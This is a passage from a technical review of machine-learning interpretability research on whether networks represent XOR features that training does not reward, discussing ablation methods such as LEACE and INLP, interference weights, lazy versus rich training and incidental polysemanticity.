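Projecting out an XOR that comes from interference can also remove much of the signal for one of its inputs. Suppose that turning a on shifts the activations by (1, 0) when b is off and by (0.8, 0.1) when b is on, and that b has a third direction of its own. The direction of a is the sum of the two shifts, (1.8, 0.1), and the direction of the XOR is their difference, (0.2, −0.1). These directions are only 30 degrees apart, so projecting out the XOR would remove about 75 per cent of the variance that a accounts for, and the loss could rise sharply even if nothing in the network used the XOR. Without noise, LEACE would remove the XOR and leave the signal for a intact, because a perfect reading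 of the XOR is uncorrelated with a, but noise would make it remove some of a too.

The loss can also stay the same after a researcher erases a feature the network uses, because a later layer can compute the feature again. For example, a later layer can recompute the XOR of a and b if both are still readable. *LEACE* reduces this problem by erasing a feature from the input to every layer in turn. Erasing parts of speech from the language model LLaMA-13B this way raised its loss from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.66. A cruder method raised the loss to 3.26, so a feature's apparent importance depends heavily on how carefully the researcher removes it.

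In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed directions from the language model BERT. Their method, INLP, trains a probe, projects out its directions and repeats until probes fail. They introduced two controls, removing the same number of random directions for comparison and giving the damaged model the correct labels to see whether its performance recovered. For the start of a phrase, which probes identified with 85 per cent accuracy, removing 36 directions changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. BERT therefore did not need this feature at the layer tested to predict words, although probes could read it there.

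INLP removes far more directions for a feature with many values. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with other methods. The table gives their results for grammatical relation, a feature with 41 possible values, such as "subject". BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1 per cent before any removal.

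| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With INLP, removing random directions reduced accuracy even more, so we can't infer anything about grammatical relations from the large drop. Mean projection and LEACE had a smaller but real effect. When the researchers supplied the correct labels, accuracy recovered to about 97 per cent after either of these methods, but only to 87 per cent after INLP.

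### Readable but apparently unused

Small transformers trained on brackets give a clearer example of the difference between what a probe can read and what the network uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on balanced strings such as ([{}]) with 20 to 40 kinds of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open. Probes could also read the depth, meaning the number of brackets open at that point. On harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates of depth correlated at 0.67 with the true values, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

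Training may still reward the network for tracking depth, because the unchanged accuracy applies to only one kind of prediction and one place in the network. The accuracy measure covered only closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners. Depth also determines whether another bracket may open, because the strings have a maximum depth, and this measure would miss that benefit. When the researchers intervened inside the attention layer, they found that the depth and distance directions help steer attention.

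Removal can also understate a component's importance because other components compensate. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), this makes ablation an unreliable tool. If the rest of the model fully compensates for a missing component, it is unclear whether to call that component irrelevant or important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for components that become important only after something else is removed. In the simplest case, two neurons hold the same feature, and removing both harms performance but removing only one does not.

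Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is present before the researcher removes anything. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they varied the strength of the signal in one or two important neurons and measured the contribution of 81 other directions. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, with no sign of a backup switching on at some point. Fifty-two were "counterweights", which oppose the signal less as it weakens. Removing a neuron therefore also reduces the opposition from its counterweights, and the change in loss combines both effects.

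### Removing a, then probing for the XOR

No one appears to have published an ablate-then-probe test on an XOR. To run one, a researcher would disable the components that carry a, retrain probes for both features on equal numbers of examples from each of the four combinations, and compare the results with the table below.

| After the removal | If the XOR is a by-product of computing a | If the network computes the XOR separately |
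|---|---|---|
| a and the XOR are both unreadable | expected | possible, if the XOR's circuit gets a from the removed parts or shares neurons with them |
| a is unreadable, the XOR is readable | unlikely, unless a survives in a form that linear probes miss | expected |
| a and the XOR are both readable | possible, if the removal was too weak | possible, for the same reason or because the XOR's own neurons reveal a |
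| a is readable, the XOR is unreadable | possible, because the XOR's signal is fainter | possible, if the removal hit the XOR's own neurons |

Three of the four outcomes fit both explanations, which supports Hoagy's concern that the test might delete a real XOR or leave some of the signal for a in place. Two tiny layers show how both can happen. Each receives a and b and makes their XOR perfectly readable. One has a neuron that detects when both are on, which produces the XOR as a by-product, while the other has two neurons just for the XOR.

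| Neurons | a after removing ReLU(a) | XOR after removing ReLU(a) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a), ReLU(b), ReLU(a + b − 1) | 75% | 75% |
| ReLU(a), ReLU(b), ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) | 100% | 100% |

The test distinguishes these layers if the researcher stops after removing the obvious neuron. In the layer with a separate XOR circuit, a can still be read perfectly, because a = b + ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a). But a careful researcher might conclude that the removal was too weak and continue until no probe could read a. That would require removing the XOR's own neurons too. Both layers would then contain only ReLU(b), and probes for both features would be 50 per cent accurate, so the test would no longer show which explanation is correct.

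Some networks have no suitable set of neurons to remove. Every neuron in Newgas's circuit responds to every input, so disabling all the neurons that carry a would disable the whole layer. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on fourth-power loss is more suitable, since each feature relies mainly on five to seven of its 50 neurons. Other features also rely on those neurons, so the researcher would have to check that b is still readable after disabling the ones that carry a. Otherwise the XOR might have disappeared because b was lost, which would be no evidence about a.

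Several controls would make the test more informative.

- **Random components of equal size.** If disabling equally active neurons that have little to do with a weakens the XOR just as much, its loss has no special connection with a.
- **A retrained probe.** The old probe's weights include neurons that no longer work, so it can fail even when the XOR is still readable. With a completely gone and b intact, the baseline for the new probe is 50 per cent instead of the usual 75.
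- **A rewarded XOR.** In the 20-bit task described earlier, the 21-neuron solution builds the rewarded XOR of x₁₃ and x₁₄ partly from the neuron for x₁₃, so removing that neuron breaks it. An XOR that falls with a can therefore still be rewarded.
- **Giving a back.** The researcher can add the true value of a to the damaged activations and retrain the probe, much as Elazar and colleagues gave BERT its labels back. A linear probe cannot make an XOR out of a and b alone. If the XOR returns, the nonlinear part of the computation must have survived in other neurons.

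A researcher could also disable neurons a few at a time, starting with those most important for a. If the XOR is a by-product, its margin should shrink along with the signal for a. If the network computes the XOR separately, the margin should change little until the researcher disables the neurons that compute it, then drop suddenly.

### The coin that stops mattering

In artificial sequences, the experimenter can make a feature useful for a while and then useless. An informal 2026 study on LessWrong, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, did this with small transformers, extending work by Shai and colleagues on belief states. The author added a random event, called a coin, that affects the state of the process generating the sequence for a time and then becomes irrelevant to every later prediction. The author expected the transformer to discard the coin's outcome at that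 point, because an efficient predictor would not keep information that no longer helps it predict.

The coin's outcome could still be read from the residual stream long after it had stopped being relevant. To test whether the network still used it, the author removed the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes. This did not change the network's predictive accuracy. The same operation sharply increased the loss when the coin was still relevant, which shows that the method could remove information the network needed.

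The author then narrowed the residual stream, expecting the network to drop the useless coin to save space, but narrowing alone did not have this effect. The suggested reason is that attention can fetch the coin's outcome again from earlier tokens whenever it is missing, so a narrow stream does not really limit the network's memory. In a further experiment with many coins over six epochs, the narrower networks did lose information, starting with the oldest coins, even though all the expired coins were equally useless.

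This is the most direct demonstration so far that a small transformer can carry a feature that has no remaining use. But it is a single study by one person, who wrote the code with the AI model Claude and did not report losses, widths or the number of training runs. The post does not mention removing random directions for comparison. Its explanation for the effect of narrowing is untested, though the author proposes repeating the experiment with a state-space model, which has to carry its memory forward because it cannot look back at earlier tokens.

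Training rewarded the network for tracking the coin while it mattered, and the same weights operate later in the sequence, so the coin is not strictly an unrewarded feature. Removal shows that the coin is useless at the later positions, but not that the network learned to track it without being rewarded for it.

### Weights that act without helping

Removing the expired coin changed nothing. Other parts of a network do change its outputs, but don't improve them and may even make them worse. A researcher who checks only whether the outputs change may think such parts are useful, while one who checks only the average loss may think they do nothing. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic separated the effect on outputs from the effect on loss in two studies of what they call interference weights.

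*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) starts with a network that compresses 100 sparse features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Multiplying the compression matrix by the reconstruction matrix gives the "virtual weight" between each input feature and each output. The task only requires connecting each feature to itself, but because the features share dimensions, the network also connects unrelated features. The researchers classified a virtual weight as real or as interference by removing it and measuring the change in loss.

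When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the real weights were large in both networks, but the interference weights of the two were unrelated. In a more complicated toy model, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two kinds. The researchers describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

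In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they trained on English text and code. They expanded all the connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs into 331 million virtual weights, and measured each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the network's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

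For a weight w that directly connects the current token to a possible next token, removal changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))), plus w if that token really does come next,

where p is the probability the network gave to that token. If w is positive, the logarithm is negative, so the weight can help only when the token sometimes comes next. The largest weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

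The harm is small because other parts of the network usually counteract the weight. With w = 2 and p = 0.001, removing such a weight lowers the loss by only about 0.0009. If p is one in a million, the gain is a thousand times smaller. There is therefore little pressure in training to correct a weight like this, however large it is. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", which led to plausible continuations in capitals.

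Across the whole network, removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total helpfulness of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. The network's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

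A researcher could measure the same two effects for the direction of an XOR.

| Effect on outputs | Effect of removal on loss | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | the XOR is inert, like the expired coin |
| some | loss rises | the network benefits from the XOR |
| some | no change on average | the XOR acts without helping overall |
| some | loss falls | the XOR interferes with the task |

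If an XOR changes the network's outputs without lowering the loss, the network uses it but training does not reward it. Detecting this requires measuring the effect on both the outputs and the loss. The effect on the loss needs to be averaged over many inputs, because Turner and colleagues found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

Removing a feature can raise the loss even if the feature was not worth having, because the rest of the network may have adjusted to its presence. For example, one feature in the one-layer transformer responds to line breaks in computer code. It receives information about position both directly and through attention, and the two signals almost cancel, so their sum is roughly constant. Removing only one signal would upset this balance and could well raise the loss, but the network might do just as well without either signal if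 it had a slightly different threshold.

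## When do unrewarded features persist, and when does training remove them?

Many features can be read from a network before training begins. Training can weaken such a feature, leave it unchanged, or strengthen it as a side effect. The outcome depends on the size of the starting weights, the noise and penalties during training, and whether the feature shares neurons with a feature the task rewards.

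### Features that the task ignores

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared image classifiers before and after training. They generated pictures of objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained each network to name only one of the three. They then fitted linear probes for all three. One network was AlexNet, whose convolutional layers detect local patterns and whose fully connected layers combine the results.

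In an untrained AlexNet, probes could identify colour perfectly after the last convolutional layer. They were less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but both were above the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing among seven classes. Accuracy for all three fell through the fully connected layers. In a second set of pictures, each showing a large letter built from copies of a small one, probes on the untrained network identified either letter with over 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing.

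Training made the target feature more readable, unless it was already at 100 per cent, and kept it highly readable in every layer. The other features became less readable but stayed above chance. As in the untrained network, they were harder for a probe to read in layers closer to the output.

Training sometimes suppressed even useful features. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied on colour, and in two layers shape was less readable than it had been before training. In each pair of equally predictive features, the networks favoured the one that was easier to read from the untrained network.

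Hermann and Lampinen also tested an XOR. Half of the 32 input bits carried an easy feature, which a linear layer could extract, and the other half carried the XOR of two bits. They trained a small network to predict a label that matched the XOR 90 per cent of the time and the easy feature between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. Probes on the last hidden layer could read the XOR reliably only when the network was using it. Once the easy feature matched the label 80 per cent of the time, the network relied more on it than on the XOR, even though the XOR was more accurate. Probes with their own hidden layer did little better at reading the XOR, but probes could read single input bits with about 80 per cent accuracy even when those bits were unrelated to the label.

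This result counts against the idea that networks represent arbitrary XORs, since even a helpful XOR could be missing. But the last hidden layer had only 64 neurons, and the 32 bits form 496 pairs. By the counting argument given earlier, linear readouts from that layer could explain at most about 13 per cent of the variance of the average XOR, with or without training. The XOR was also unreadable before training, so there was nothing for training to preserve.

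### Salience is a poor sign of reward

Rewarded features differ greatly in salience, so a faint feature may still be a rewarded one, even if training suppresses features the task ignores. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several independent features at once. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The variance it accounted for kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

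The order of learning explained part of the gap, since training the hard feature first narrowed it, but the easy feature still took up more variance. A network can also build a hard feature from various intermediate combinations of its inputs, which take up variance too. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance of every pattern of its input bits, the gap disappeared.

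Features that were on in 10 per cent of inputs also took up less variance than equally difficult features that were on in half, partly because variance itself depends on frequency. If two such features shift the activations by the same distance, the rarer one has only 36 per cent as much variance as the other (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

These biases were common but not universal. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, slightly reversed the preference for easy features in networks trained to convergence with the Adam algorithm. In some image networks with skip connections, shape accounted for most variance, although it was the feature they learned most slowly.

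The network used the faint features to produce its answers. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along each feature's direction and could reverse the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a smaller shift. When they kept only the top two principal components of the activations, accuracy stayed perfect for the easy feature but fell to chance for the hard one, which needed at least four components.

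This weakens one reading of Marks's results on LLaMA-2-13B, where the XOR of "Alice" and "not" began to appear only at about the sixth principal component. Interference would produce a faint XOR, but so might training that rewards the XOR, because XORs are hard to compute and networks tend to learn them late. It would be better to compare a candidate XOR with a rewarded XOR of the same frequency in the same network. The 20-bit task described earlier includes a rewarded XOR that could be used for this.

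### Learned early, discarded later

A network can also gain information during training and later lose it. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) tracked this with a measure they call usable information. It is the uncertainty about a label, in bits, minus the loss of a small neural network trained to predict that label from the activations. For a label with two equally likely values, it is 1 bit if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing.

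In their smaller task, the network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target, and has to choose the target that matches the dominant colour. The correct direction is therefore the XOR of the dominant colour and the arrangement of the targets. The network needs the colour only until it has worked out the direction. In a network with five small layers, the last layer ended up with 1 bit of information about direction and almost none about colour.

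The outcome changed when the researchers first trained the network to report the colour for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and then switched it to the direction task. Colour information declined but never disappeared. Two networks with the same final task can therefore retain different information if they start that task from different weights.

Kleinman and colleagues then trained an 18-layer network to classify photographs from ten numbered classes only by whether the class number was odd or even. Information about the exact class rose early in training, then fell around epoch 100 until the last layer held no more than the odd-or-even answer implies. The decoder used to measure this information was a nonlinear network, so the decline doesn't just mean that the information became harder for a linear decoder to read.

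The decline occurred only with batches of 128 examples or fewer and a large initial learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a lower rate of 0.01, class information rose and stayed, and accuracy was 95.8 per cent, close to the 96.5 and 96.8 per cent of networks that discarded it. The researchers attribute the decline to a bias towards simpler solutions that comes from training with small batches and large steps. They saw no clear rise and fall in a similar experiment that sorted 100 classes into 20 groups.

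The exact class was probably useful while the network was learning, because odd and even are arbitrary groupings here and recognising the class is a natural way to find the answer. Like the quiet features that faded in the most heavily trained algorithmic networks, the exact class is better evidence about how training removes information than about how unrewarded features arise.

### Lazy and rich training

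Whether a network keeps the features that its random starting weights made readable depends largely on how much training changes those weights. In lazy training, the hidden weights barely change and the network learns mostly by adjusting its readout. In rich training, the hidden weights change substantially and the hidden layer comes to reflect the task. Larger starting weights favour lazy training. In *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022), networks learn XOR much faster with large starting weights, because the random hidden layer already spreads the inputs out enough for a readout to compute XOR. Lazy training can need more data, however. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks trained to tell whether two symbols were the same needed more examples the lazier their training was.

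Lazy training should preserve unrewarded features because the hidden weights hardly move. The hidden activations therefore hardly change, and any XOR that was readable before training is still readable afterwards.

The gradient of the weight from an input bit to a hidden neuron is the average, over the training examples, of the bit's value times an error signal. If the bit is centred on zero and unrelated to the task, the positive and negative contributions roughly cancel, so in rich training the weight stays near its starting value while the weights on useful bits grow. If the weights start at around 0.01 and the useful ones reach 1, the unrelated bit contributes only about a ten-thousandth as much variance as a useful one. The bit is still encoded in the hidden layer, but even slight noise could hide it from a probe.

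*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) tested both regimes on the same network, which had one hidden ReLU layer. The network received a picture of a blob and a signal indicating whether to judge the blob's horizontal or vertical position. With large starting weights, the hidden layer kept both positions in both tasks. With small starting weights, it compressed the position that the current task did not need. The networks with large starting weights learned up to ten times faster but were less robust to noisy inputs. Neither position was strictly unrewarded, because each was needed in one of the tasks.

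Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, trained recurrent networks of 50 ReLU neurons to compute the XOR of a colour and a shape. The colour appeared first, and the shape joined it later. The shape could also be wide or narrow, but the networks never needed its width to compute the answer. The researchers varied the noise inside the network and a penalty on the neurons' activity, training ten networks for each of 25 combinations. They also varied the starting weights on the inputs.

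| Training condition | Colour, before the shape appears | Width, never needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise, low penalty | highly readable | highly readable |
| High noise, low penalty | highly readable | poorly readable |
| Medium noise, medium penalty | weakly readable | poorly readable |
| Input weights start at zero | becomes readable during training | stays near chance |
| Input weights start large | at ceiling throughout | at ceiling throughout |

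The network did the task well under nearly all combinations of noise and penalty, so good performance did not indicate whether it had kept the width. Width was not in any combination more readable than early colour, which the network needed a moment later.

Suppose the width shifts the activations by +δ or −δ, equally often and independently of everything else. This shift adds ‖δ‖² to the average squared activity. If the penalty is λ/2 times the squared activity, the shift adds λ‖δ‖²/2 to the loss and brings no benefit. Training therefore shrinks δ, but the pull towards zero is λδ, which weakens as δ shrinks. This may be one reason why Stroud and colleagues never saw width fall completely to chance in their main experiments. They suggest that strongly suppressing inputs is difficult for recurrent networks.

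The closest comparison for an unneeded XOR comes from *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, which combines recordings from monkeys with a simple model. In its second experiment, the monkeys saw two sets of two colours. In each set, one colour meant that a square would bring a reward and the other meant that a diamond would. The monkeys needed only this meaning to do the task, not the set or the XOR of set and meaning. As they learned, decoders became worse at reading the set and the XOR, but not the meaning.

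The model had 400 units, and its inputs were the meaning, the set and their XOR. Without an activity penalty, the units kept responding to a random mixture of all three. With a strong penalty, they came to respond only to the meaning. But because the XOR was an input, the model didn't have to compute it, and training could remove it by shrinking the weights on that one input. The monkeys' brains may not have had to compute the XOR either, because the four colours were separate stimuli.

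An XOR is harder to remove when it is a by-product of rewarded computation. If it is readable because the network needs a, b and their AND, no penalty can remove it without also removing one of those three.

Rich training can even strengthen distinctions that the task ignores. The experiments of Alleman and colleagues, in which untrained groupings became easier to read in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks, have an explanation in the update to a neuron's input weights:

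Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w · xᵢ) xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the inputs xᵢ, εᵢ is the error signal and f′ is the slope of the neuron's response. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 for inputs that activate the neuron and 0 for the rest. The neuron therefore learns only from inputs it already responds to, and a small random preference for one of them grows. A tanh neuron has a shallow slope wherever its response is already strong, positive or negative, so it learns more from the other inputs and its preferences even out. To test this explanation, Alleman and colleagues capped the ReLU at 1 so that it levelled off at both ends. The networks then behaved almost exactly like tanh networks.

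Knowing that training was rich is therefore not enough to predict which features survive. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues more generally that "rich" covers many kinds of learning, depending on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

### Neurons that serve two features by chance

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is that the network has too few neurons, but an informal study showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there is room for every feature. The study's term for this is incidental polysemanticity. Its networks passed n features through m neurons, with m at least n, and learned to reconstruct them as ReLU(WWᵀx). Each training input had exactly one active feature, and a penalty on the absolute size of the activations encouraged the networks to use few neurons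 for each feature.

Let Wᵢ be the list of weights connecting feature i to the neurons. While interference between features is weak, weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink, where λ is the strength of the penalty. As ‖Wᵢ‖ approaches 1, this threshold rises until only one neuron remains connected to the feature, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start. With m neurons, two features end up on the same neuron with probability 1/m. With n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so about n²/(2m) pairs share a neuron.

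In about half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and the neuron ends up representing only one of them. In the other half, the neuron's output is positive for one feature and negative for the other. The final ReLU keeps the two apart, so training leaves both on the neuron. With n features and m neurons, about n²/(4m) neurons remain shared. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons and four in a network of 4,096. The results over this range of widths fitted the formula.

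The study did not look for XORs, but its equations imply that some would appear. If features a and b share a neuron with weights 1 and −1, their outputs are ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), which sum to a XOR b. The outputs are wrong when both features are on, but that never happened in training, so the error did not increase the training loss. The task did not reward this XOR, and the network had more neurons than it needed. Such XORs would be rare, though. In the network with 4,096 neurons, they would involve about four of the 32,640 pairs of features, so these chance collisions could not explain XORs that are readable for most pairs.

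A commenter on the study predicted that sharing would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features were on together often enough, because training would then penalise the errors. The researchers agreed that their result depended on features rarely being on together, but argued that this is true of most unrelated features. They had not tested other frequencies. Extra neurons do not necessarily help to separate features. Casper, Boix and colleagues found in *Frivolous Units* that many neurons in wider image classifiers were removable or redundant.

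### Do useless XORs vanish as the loss approaches its minimum?

In the discussion of Marks's experiments, Gwern predicted that XORs without a clear use would disappear as a model's loss approached its minimum. Evidence from smaller networks suggests that a low loss is not enough to remove such features. If a feature has no effect on the outputs, the task loss produces no gradient that would remove it, and the gradient of that loss shrinks as the network approaches a perfect solution. The image classifiers with small learning rates kept information about the exact class and reached almost the same accuracy as those that discarded it. The recurrent networks with little noise and a low penalty kept the width and still performed well.

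Training removes an unrewarded feature only if keeping it raises the loss. Noise and activity penalties can have this effect. So can competition for space, which may be why the narrower transformers in the coin experiment lost their oldest expired coins. Gwern was thinking of XORs that a model computes before they have any use, but that might prove useful later. These would take up neurons that the model could use for something else, so competition might well remove them.

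Hoagy suggested that interference comes from a messy way of computing that fits more into the same number of layers. If so, a model under pressure to lower its loss further might instead keep the XORs, because computing each feature cleanly would leave room for fewer features.

Pressure for sparsity also has mixed effects. It removed the unneeded XOR in the model of the monkeys' task, where that XOR had its own weights. In the study of incidental polysemanticity, the penalty concentrated each feature on a single neuron, which caused the collisions between features. In Newgas's networks, weight decay favoured the densely shared circuit, which makes XORs easy to read. A penalty will therefore probably remove XORs of bits that the task ignores more readily than XORs of bits that several rewarded computations use. No published experiment appears to have compared these two kinds of XOR in the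 same network.
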